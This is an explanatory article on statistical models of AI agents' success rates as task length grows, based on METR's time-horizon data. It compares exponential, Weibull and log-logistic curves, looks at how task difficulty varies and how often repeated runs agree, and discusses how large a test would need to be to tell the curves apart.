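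Ord warned in a footnote to the original case for a constant hazard rate that averaging tasks with different rates gives a thicker tail and makes the hazard appear to fall. Ord raised the same possibility about people. Human testers had about a 50% success rate at an hour and a half. A constant hazard would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. They may have been better at recovering from mistakes, or the group may have included some much stronger people.

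The fitted curve is compatible even with a hazard rate that rises within every task. Zhao gives each task its own Weibull curve, with the same exponent k but a different difficulty. This k applies within a single task, unlike the k fitted earlier to all of an agent's results. A log-logistic curve with tail exponent β can come from any within-task k of at least β. With β = 0.8, for example, the hazard within each task could fall (k = 0.8), stay constant (k = 1) or rise steeply (k = 2), and the success curve would be identical. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazard rates and widely varying difficulty, fitting a single Weibull curve to the results gave an exponent of 0.53. Real agents have exponents about as low, so their exponents are not evidence that the hazard falls within tasks.

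### One task in six, or a one-in-six gamble

The difference matters most to someone who can try again. If each attempt at a month-long task has an independent 17% chance of success, ten attempts give an 84% chance of at least one success, assuming that someone can recognise it. If the agent always completes the same 17% of tasks and never completes the rest, the chance after ten attempts is still 17%. In the example with three kinds of task, it is 33%, because ten attempts are enough to complete nearly all of the easy tasks but almost none of the others.

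A trial run is also more useful if the agent is dependable on some tasks. After one success, a company could hand over similar work with some confidence. If the agent instead had a one-in-six chance on every task, the next attempt would still fail five times in six. METR warns that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, because failures are costly or hard to detect. No month-long task would qualify if the odds were one in six on all of them, but some might if difficulty varied enough.

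The evidence suggests that an agent's chance of success varies widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. METR reported that GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of such tasks and failed in every run on another third. METR does six runs per task, and if each run had a 50% chance of success, all six would end the same way on only 3% of tasks.

Six straight successes on a task don't establish that an agent is reliable at it. An agent with a 90% success rate has a 53% chance of succeeding six times in a row, and six out of six is compatible with a true rate as low as 61% at the 95% confidence level. The data are therefore much stronger evidence that success rates differ between tasks than that the agent is perfectly reliable on any of them.

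The same agreement appears across the 26 models that Nguyen and Fithian studied. Only 17% of run sets had mixed results. If the runs were independent, about 40% would have, even allowing for the many tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for a given model.

Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model allows for two causes of this. A task can be harder than others of its length for every AI model, and an AI model can be unusually good or bad at a particular task. Either way, the eighth run of a task adds much less information than the first run of a new one, so their fit gives less weight to sets with many runs.

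One of the alternative fits in Barry's note for METR (2026) made a milder correction, giving runs of the same task a correlation of 0.1. For tasks with an average success rate of 50%, that would make six runs unanimous about 9% of the time, far below GPT-5's two thirds. Barry's results for individual tasks also show uneven success. On four public machine learning problems rated at 8 hours, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of runs. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100% of runs on three of them and 86% on the other, though its fitted curve gives about 56% for that length. METR chose these problems because Opus 4.5 had not mastered them, so they aren't representative, but the results don't look as if each task had a roughly even chance of success.

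### Typical and average tasks

When difficulty varies this much, the success rate on a task of average difficulty for its length can be very different from the average success rate over all tasks of that length. Jonas Moss calls the first the typical success rate and the second the marginal success rate in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*.

In the mixture that gives β = 1, half of the tasks have hazard rates below (log 2)/h, so a task of median difficulty has the success curve 2^(−t/h). This is the exponential curve with the same 50% horizon as the whole mixture. The two main curves can therefore both be right, the exponential for the median task and the log-logistic for the average over tasks. With a 12-hour horizon, the median month-long task has a 0.0065% chance of success, while the average chance is 6.7%.

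At lengths well below the horizon, the average success rate is lower than the rate on a typical task. A typical task is already almost certain to succeed, so unusually easy tasks can barely raise the average, while unusually hard ones can still lower it. In Moss's analysis, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon is about 21 minutes for typical tasks but only 0.8 minutes for the average. The gap is much smaller in the mixture with β = 1, where the 80% horizon is 0.32h for typical tasks and 0.25h for the average. Moss's result requires a much wider spread of difficulty, and Moss did find that a sizable share of tasks were as hard for agents as tasks 22 times longer.

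After Thomas Kwa and Barry objected, Moss conceded that it was wrong to call METR's published 80% horizons typical, but their estimates still differed. For one recent agent, Moss estimated an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for the average, while METR estimated 42 minutes. Barry's model of varying difficulty gave 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent agents.

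Barry suspected that Moss's spread was too wide because it included tasks for which METR had only guessed the human time. A two-hour task that METR wrongly rates at 20 minutes looks like an extremely hard 20-minute task. This is plausible, and if it is correct, some of the apparent variation in difficulty is error in the human times.

The marginal rate is the right forecast for a month-long task when nothing else is known about it. Someone with a particular project in mind should adjust it, possibly by a lot. For example, 17% is too high if the agent has already failed at similar projects several times.

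### What a second run reveals

Running the same task twice can separate these possibilities. The pass² curve gives the chance that two runs of a task of length t both succeed. If the task has a constant hazard rate λ, that chance is

e^(−λt) · e^(−λt) = e^(−λ·2t)

which is also the chance that one run succeeds at a task with the same rate and twice the length. This holds for every λ, so it holds for the average too, and pass²(t) = S(2t). On a logarithmic axis, the pass² curve is the ordinary success curve shifted by exactly one doubling.

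If the hazard rises within each task, doubling the task's length more than doubles the accumulated hazard, so a task less than twice as long accumulates as much hazard as two runs of the original. If the hazard falls, the task must be more than twice as long. In Zhao's model the shift is 1/k doublings, where k is the within-task exponent. There is no shift if, on any given task, the agent either always succeeds or always fails.

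For the 17% success rate on month-long tasks, with β = 0.6 and a 12-hour horizon, the possibilities are:

| Assumption about month-long tasks | Two runs both succeed | Second succeeds if the first did |
|---|---|---|
| Same 17% chance on every task | 2.9% | 17% |
| Varying difficulty, falling hazard (k = 0.8) | 11% | 64% |
| Varying difficulty, constant hazard (k = 1) | 12% | 70% |
| Varying difficulty, rising hazard (k = 2) | 14% | 84% |
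| Each task always or never solved | 17% | 100% |

Running a few dozen tasks twice each could rule out the pure gamble. Telling a falling hazard from a rising one is much harder, because it requires distinguishing 11% from 14%.

The GPT-5 results allow a rough version of this test. If the third of tasks that GPT-5 sometimes solves have success rates spread evenly between one in six and five in six, two random runs on the same task both succeed about 42% of the time. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, the figure would be 25%. Constant hazard rates with GPT-5's exponent of 0.81 would give 36%, so the runs agree somewhat more than constant rates predict. METR's thirds are too approximate to support a stronger conclusion.

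### Zhao's reanalysis

Zhao estimated the shift from METR's public records of individual runs, which contain 41,629 runs on TH1.0, the original suite, and 24,008 on TH1.1. The two suites share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so the second is not an independent replication of the first. Neither includes the newer, longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used. METR counts only 14 tasks of 8 hours or more in TH1.0, less than half the number in TH1.1.

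No agent in either suite had a 95% interval for the shift entirely above one doubling, in any of the analyses that Zhao counts as evidence. The data therefore give no sign that hazard rates fall within tasks. Most results for frontier models, which Zhao defines as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, point the other way. The table counts the frontier models whose whole interval lies below one doubling, which suggests a rising hazard:

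| Runs and tasks included | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All tasks weighted equally | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Tasks of 4 hours or less | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks with timed human attempts | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | — | 0 of 6 |

For Opus 4.6, the estimated shift is 0.53 doublings, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.93. If the shift were the same for month-long tasks, a second run would succeed about 83% of the time after a first success, with a range from 72% to 90%. The predicted 17% success rate would then be much closer to reliable success on one task in six than to a 17% chance on every task. This estimate extrapolates from tasks of at most 30 hours, but even a constant hazard would give a 70% success rate on the second run.

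The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker, because in TH1.1 it depends on how METR obtained the human times. Using only tasks that people completed under timed conditions removes every significant result. Fewer tasks give wider intervals, which may explain some of this, but the estimates also change. The median shift across all eligible TH1.1 models is 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with timed tasks and 0.98 with estimated ones. The sets of models differ slightly, but the combined figure is suspiciously lower than both of its parts. Timed and estimated tasks may differ in difficulty, and estimated times are more common among long tasks, so pooling them could make runs agree more at some lengths for reasons unrelated to progress within a task. Zhao lists changing task composition and errors in human times as possible explanations but has not established either.

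Random errors in human times would probably hide a rising hazard rather than create one. They flatten the success curve, so a larger shift is needed to account for the same gap between one success and two. This could explain the high median for estimated tasks, but not why the timed tasks also have a higher median than the full set.

Several other assumptions are necessary, and the data can't verify them:

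- **Independent runs.** Runs of the same task must have nothing in common except the task and the agent. If a server fault spoils every run launched that evening, the runs agree for the wrong reason, and the hazard seems to rise. Zhao therefore compared runs that started in different batches, which gave the second row of the table. A direct test found no clear excess agreement within batches, but in simulations it usually missed a true excess correlation of 0.1.
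- **The same mix of difficulty at every length.** This is doubtful for METR's suite, where short and long tasks come from different collections.
- **Reruns unrelated to difficulty.** If METR repeated hard, long tasks more often than easy ones, for example, the estimated shift could be wrong.
- **A log-logistic success curve.** Zhao can drop the assumption that each task follows a Weibull curve, but still relies on this one.

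Zhao's fits to TH1.0 also gave slopes slightly above 1 for o3 (1.07) and GPT-5 (1.11). Slopes above 1 would by themselves rule out a mixture of constant rates. METR's published horizons for these agents imply slopes of 0.91 and 0.81, though the regularisation error had flattened those curves. Zhao gives no intervals for the fitted slopes, so they are only weak evidence against such a mixture.

Zhao cites a second analysis of the same runs, an October 2026 preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which found an effect of about the same size. The horizon at which four runs all succeed was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, a shift of a little over 0.6 doublings each time the number of runs doubles. Constant hazard rates would make it four times shorter.

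### Progress within a task

The hazard in the fitted curve can fall because the projects that survive longer tend to be easier, even if agents don't become more reliable as they get further into a task. With a 12-hour horizon and β = 0.8, an agent that has completed three weeks of a month-long project has an 82% chance of getting through the fourth, under the prefix assumption. If each project has a constant failure rate but the rates differ between projects, 82% is the correct average over the projects still on track. But a project with a rate of one failure per 80 human-hours has a 61% chance of surviving any given week, including the fourth. Three good weeks are evidence that a project is easy, so they should make a manager more optimistic about the fourth only if the manager doesn't already know the project's rate.

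Zhao's results don't establish that agents get worse as they work through a task. Errors may compound, so that the hazard rises during the task. Or a two-day task may be more than twice as hard as a one-day task from the first hour, in which case the prefix assumption is wrong. METR's records fit both explanations because they contain no task at more than one length.

Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on opening portions of the same task. If an agent completes the first half of a task 60% of the time, it should complete the whole task 36% of the time under a constant hazard. A higher figure would mean that attempts that reach the second half are less likely to fail there than in the first half, and a lower figure would mean that they are more likely to. The experiment would need many tasks because difficulty could still vary between the halves, but it would directly measure progress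 within a task.

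## Testing which tail the data support

Researchers need only the success curve to forecast average success on month-long tasks. As long as the mix of task difficulty stays the same, the forecast doesn't depend on whether the curve flattens because agents grow more reliable during a task or because tasks differ in difficulty. Researchers have therefore compared curves by how well each one fits agents' results. A constant hazard rate fits badly. Researchers can't tell from these results whether the log-logistic or the Weibull curve is better, although the two give very different forecasts for month-long tasks.

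### Hamilton's fits and Ord's change of mind

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve and a log-logistic curve to METR's results for 14 language models. A Weibull curve with k = 1 is exponential, so the fitted k tests whether the hazard rate is constant. It was below 1 for every model. Zhao reports Hamilton's k values as 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for human testers.

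Hamilton compared the Weibull and log-logistic curves using the Bayesian information criterion, which scores a curve by how probable it makes the recorded results, with a penalty for each adjustable number. Both curves have two adjustable numbers, so the penalties are equal and the comparison depends only on fit. The Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the log-logistic for the other seven. A joint analysis of all the models slightly favoured the log-logistic.

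These fits led Ord to give up the constant hazard rate, since k was significantly below 1 in each. Ord also observed that k had hardly changed as models improved. Nearly all the progress showed up as changes in the curve's other parameter, which stretches it towards longer tasks without changing its shape.

Ord slightly favoured the Weibull over the other remaining curve because it seemed more plausible in advance, but stressed that the data don't show which tail is correct. Plausibility in advance is a weak reason to prefer the Weibull, because a curve fitted to hundreds of tasks partly reflects how much those tasks differ.

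A single model's k is also very noisy. Claude Opus 4.5 had a long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon, so Ord expected its k to be low, like the human k. The fitted k was instead close to other models', which puzzled Ord.

These differences have a large effect on forecasts for month-long tasks. With a 12-hour horizon, a Weibull curve predicts 16% success at the human k of 0.37, 3.5% at 0.6 and 0.06% at 0.9. The 16% figure is almost the same as the log-logistic forecast with β = 0.6, so the choice of curve family can matter less than the shape parameter.

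A k below 1 is weaker evidence about long tasks than it seems, because failures on easy tasks lower k just as they lower β. Suppose an agent has a 12-hour horizon and fails 2% of one-minute tasks. The Weibull curve through both points has a k of 0.54, regardless of how the agent does on tasks longer than 12 hours. Hamilton's fits are good evidence against one constant rate over the whole measured range, but for a strong agent, much of that evidence may come from tasks far shorter than its horizon.

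### Why good fits say little about the tail

Fitting adjusts a curve's two numbers until it matches the results where there are most of them. Any two reasonable curves then end up close together over the measured range. The table compares a log-logistic curve with β = 0.6 and a Weibull curve with k = 0.49, which have the same 50% and 80% horizons:

| Human time | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|
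| 1 minute | 98.1% | 97.3% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 90% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 81% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 67% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 34% |
| 167 hours | 17% | 8% |
| 2,000 hours | 4.4% | 0.02% |

The curves differ by at most three percentage points for tasks up to 30 hours, the length of the longest task in TH1.1. Telling them apart at 30 hours would take about 1,700 independent tasks of that length, but TH1.1 has only 31 tasks of 8 hours or more.

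### Predicting tasks left out of the fit

Barry's March 2026 comparison for METR covered about a dozen methods. Some kept the logistic curve but changed how the fit treats errors or repeated attempts. Others replaced it with a Weibull or Cauchy curve. The rest, such as a rolling average over tasks within a factor of two in length, assumed no particular formula. Barry scored all the methods on task families left out of the fit, the same test that favoured a shared slope.

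The Weibull curve, the local regression and most of the other logistic fits performed almost as well as the shared-slope logistic curve. For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon.

This comparison tests interpolation, because when Barry removes a family of 8-hour tasks, other tasks of about 8 hours usually remain. A curve can therefore predict the missing family well and still be wrong at 167 hours. A better test of extrapolation would remove every task above some length, say 4 hours, fit the curves to the rest and predict the long tasks. Even that would only test predictions up to 30 hours.

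Barry's list also omits the exponential curve. This matters little when fitting a single agent, because the Weibull curve becomes exponential at k = 1. But it leaves a gap in the comparison on missing families, where nobody has scored a constant hazard rate alongside the other curves. A one-parameter curve might do better there than its fit suggests, for the same reason that a shared slope beats separate ones.

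The local regression gives an idea of how thin the data are at the long end, because it doesn't assume a formula that sets the shape of the tail. When Barry added random errors to the human times, some of the local regression curves for Opus 4.6 never dropped to 50%. Results that sometimes fail to locate the 50% horizon provide little evidence about success at 14 times that length.

### A bend in the line

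Nguyen and Fithian asked in October 2026 whether the log odds fall in a straight line. They replaced the line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and required only that longer tasks never be easier than shorter ones. All 26 agents share the same spline, but each has its own ability. METR had already tried a separate spline for each agent without improving on the logistic curve, probably because each agent has too few results to determine such a flexible shape.

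This shared spline is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian tested two versions of it on task families left out of the fit, one of which also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Both versions predicted better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest agents, the spline and the straight line nearly coincide.

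The near-straight stretch above 30 minutes is mild evidence for the log-logistic curve over the exponential, whose log odds should fall more and more steeply as tasks get longer. The evidence is only mild because Nguyen and Fithian kept the logistic formula throughout and let only the effect of task length vary. They didn't fit a Weibull or exponential curve with the same flexibility.

The flat stretch is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating. It covers almost four doublings of task length, while the gap between the longest measured task, at 30 hours, and a work month is only two and a half. Another stretch like it could therefore cover the whole gap. Nguyen and Fithian say there is no reason in advance to expect longer tasks to follow the line, and that the curve could become flat or steep.

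The consequences are large. With the shared slope of 0.84 and a horizon of 8 hours 20 minutes, Opus 4.6 has a predicted success rate of about 25% at 30 hours. What happens by 167 hours depends on the slope in between:

| Slope from 30 to 167 hours | Success at a month |
|---|---|
| Flat | 25% |
| Same as before (0.84) | 7.5% |
| Twice as steep (1.68) | 1.9% |

Extending the spline to longer tasks runs into the same problem. Nguyen and Fithian use a natural spline, which continues as a straight line beyond its last data point. Its forecast for month-long tasks would therefore again follow a power law, because of the spline's form rather than how agents performed.

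### Longer tasks and real work

The obvious remedy is longer tasks. METR's November 2026 update added some, along with more open-ended ones, as Newsroom America reports.

Every curve can match both a 40-hour horizon and a doubling time of 3.6 months, so these figures can't be used to tell which tail is right. Testing the tail requires success rates on tasks several times longer than an agent's horizon.

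METR could tell the two tails apart with fewer of the new tasks if it also ran older agents on them. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon and β = 0.6, the log-logistic curve predicts 30% success on month-long tasks and the matching Weibull curve predicts 25%, so distinguishing them takes about 470 tasks. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the predictions are 17% and 8%, and about 70 tasks are enough. The older agent's results could then be used to predict how newer agents do on tasks of several months, provided that the curve keeps its shape as agents improve.

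Company data offer another check because they come from tasks that weren't designed as tests. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human help. Naam calculates that a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, which is therefore about 12 minutes.

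These two points give a rough slope. If we take 2.8 hours as the middle of OpenAI's range, the odds of success fall from 4 to 0.85 as tasks get 14 times longer, so β is about 0.58. With the adjusted 80% horizon of 16 minutes, β is about 0.65. Both values are near the bottom of the range from METR's tasks. An exponential curve through OpenAI's 46% would have an 80% horizon of 49 minutes, so a constant failure rate also fits this work badly.

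The slope is uncertain, however. The 12-minute figure may itself come from a fitted curve, in which case β partly reflects that fit's assumptions. OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to hand over, and they probably choose differently for short and long ones. Success also varied widely with the kind of work, from 25% for writing code that serves models to 79% for monitoring training runs.

Both of OpenAI's points lie at or below about three hours, where the tail has barely begun. A log-logistic curve through them gives a 7% success rate at one month, while a Weibull curve gives 0.5%. OpenAI's figures are useful evidence that the slope is shallow for real work below the horizon, but they leave the tail as uncertain as METR's do.

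### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose an agent has a 12-hour horizon and the log-logistic curve with β = 0.6 is correct. The next table gives the approximate number of independent tasks, each attempted once, needed for an 80% chance of rejecting the other curve, using a test with a 5% risk of rejecting that curve when it is correct.

| Task length | Log-logistic | Exponential | Tasks to reject exponential | Weibull, k = 0.49 | Tasks to reject Weibull |
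|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 40% | 25% | 58 | 38% | 3,700 |
| 40 hours | 33% | 10% | 16 | 29% | 780 |
| 167 hours | 17% | 0.0065% | 9 | 8% | 70 |

On month-long tasks, a single success is nearly enough to reject the exponential curve. With 16 such tasks, the chance of at least one success is 95% under the log-logistic curve with β = 0.6 and about 0.1% under the exponential. Sixteen failures would be evidence against that log-logistic curve, though not necessarily against a steeper one. With the shared slope of 0.84 and its shorter horizon, the predicted success rate is 7.5%, so a 95% chance of at least one success requires 39 tasks.

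Rejecting the Weibull curve takes much more work. Having one person complete each of 70 month-long tasks would take nearly 12,000 hours, or about six work years, not counting failed attempts or building the tasks. Sixteen tasks would take about 2,700 hours. A well-funded evaluator could afford the 16-task test, which would settle whether month-long success is negligible but not whether the tail is a true power law.

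Testing weaker agents on existing tasks would cost even less. If its hazard rate is constant, an agent with a one-hour horizon has at most a 0.39% chance of completing each of TH1.1's 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and at most an 11% chance of completing at least one. Under the log-logistic curve with β = 1, the chance of completing at least one is between 64% and 97%, depending on how the tasks are spread between 8 and 30 hours. But this test is very sensitive to errors in the human times.

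### What could spoil the test

These calculations treat the horizon as known. If the horizon were 66 hours, the top of Opus 4.6's 95% interval, the exponential curve would give the same 17% success rate on month-long tasks as the log-logistic curve with a 12-hour horizon. Sixteen such tasks would then have a 95% chance of yielding at least one success under either curve.

Testing at two task lengths distinguishes the curves. On any exponential curve, the success rate on tasks seven times longer is the original rate raised to the seventh power. If an agent completes 40% of 24-hour tasks, the exponential predicts about 0.16% at 168 hours, while the log-logistic curve predicts 17%. An exponential with a 66-hour horizon would also give 17% at 168 hours, but it predicts 78% at 24 hours, and about nine tasks of that length would usually rule it out.

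Related tasks also weaken the test, though less visibly. Building a month-long task is expensive, so an evaluator will be tempted to make several from one codebase or research problem. If 16 tasks come from four such groups, and the agent completes either everything in a group or nothing, there are only four independent tests. The chance of at least one success under the log-logistic curve then falls from 95% to 53%. Zhao and others have found that repeated runs of one task mostly end the same way, so rerunning tasks is no substitute for adding new ones.

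Errors in estimates of how long tasks take humans can make an agent's success curve appear to have a heavy tail when it doesn't. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate and a 12-hour horizon, and is tested on tasks rated at a month (167 hours). Suppose also that 80% of those tasks have true lengths within a factor of 4 of that rating, the spread Barry found in researchers' guesses. A few of the tasks then take only a day or two, and the agent often completes them. Its average success rate on tasks rated at a month is about 2.8%, more than 400 times the 0.0065% for tasks that truly take a month.

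The log-logistic forecast rises only slightly, from 17% to about 19%, so the two curves can still be told apart. But one success in 16 would no longer rule out a constant rate, which has more than a one-in-three chance of producing at least one success. Three or more successes would be convincing evidence for the log-logistic curve, because they have about a 60% chance under that curve and a 1% chance under the constant rate.

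The same errors undermine the test with weaker agents. If the human times for 8-hour tasks are guesses of this quality, an agent with a one-hour horizon and a constant hazard rate would complete nearly 7% of them instead of 0.39%. Most of METR's ratings at that length are guesses, so a weak agent's few successes could easily be on tasks whose times were overestimated. Timing people on the long tasks would improve this test more than adding more tasks with guessed times.

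The hardest problem to fix is probably the choice of long tasks. An evaluator needs to score them, preferably with a program, and few month-long projects have a clear specification and an automatic check. Those that do are also the kind of work that suits agents best. Suppose a constant hazard rate holds for ordinary work, but the month-long tasks in a suite are only as hard for agents as ordinary tasks a quarter as long. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would complete 9% of them, and would have a 78% chance of completing at least one out of 16. The result would look like a power law, but it wouldn't measure how well the agent does an ordinary month of work.

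Adding judgment-heavy tasks can instead make the curve fall more steeply. METR's update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. If a suite had many such tasks among its long tasks and few among its short ones, success would drop sharply with length even if length itself made little difference.

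A fair test would therefore take short and long tasks from the same source, such as a company's finished projects with recorded working hours. The evaluator would choose the tasks before anyone knew which were easy to score or which an agent could do, and would pay people to judge the results that a program can't score. This would cost more per task than an automatically scored suite, but 16 tasks chosen this way would be better evidence about a month of ordinary work than 70 chosen because they were easy to check.
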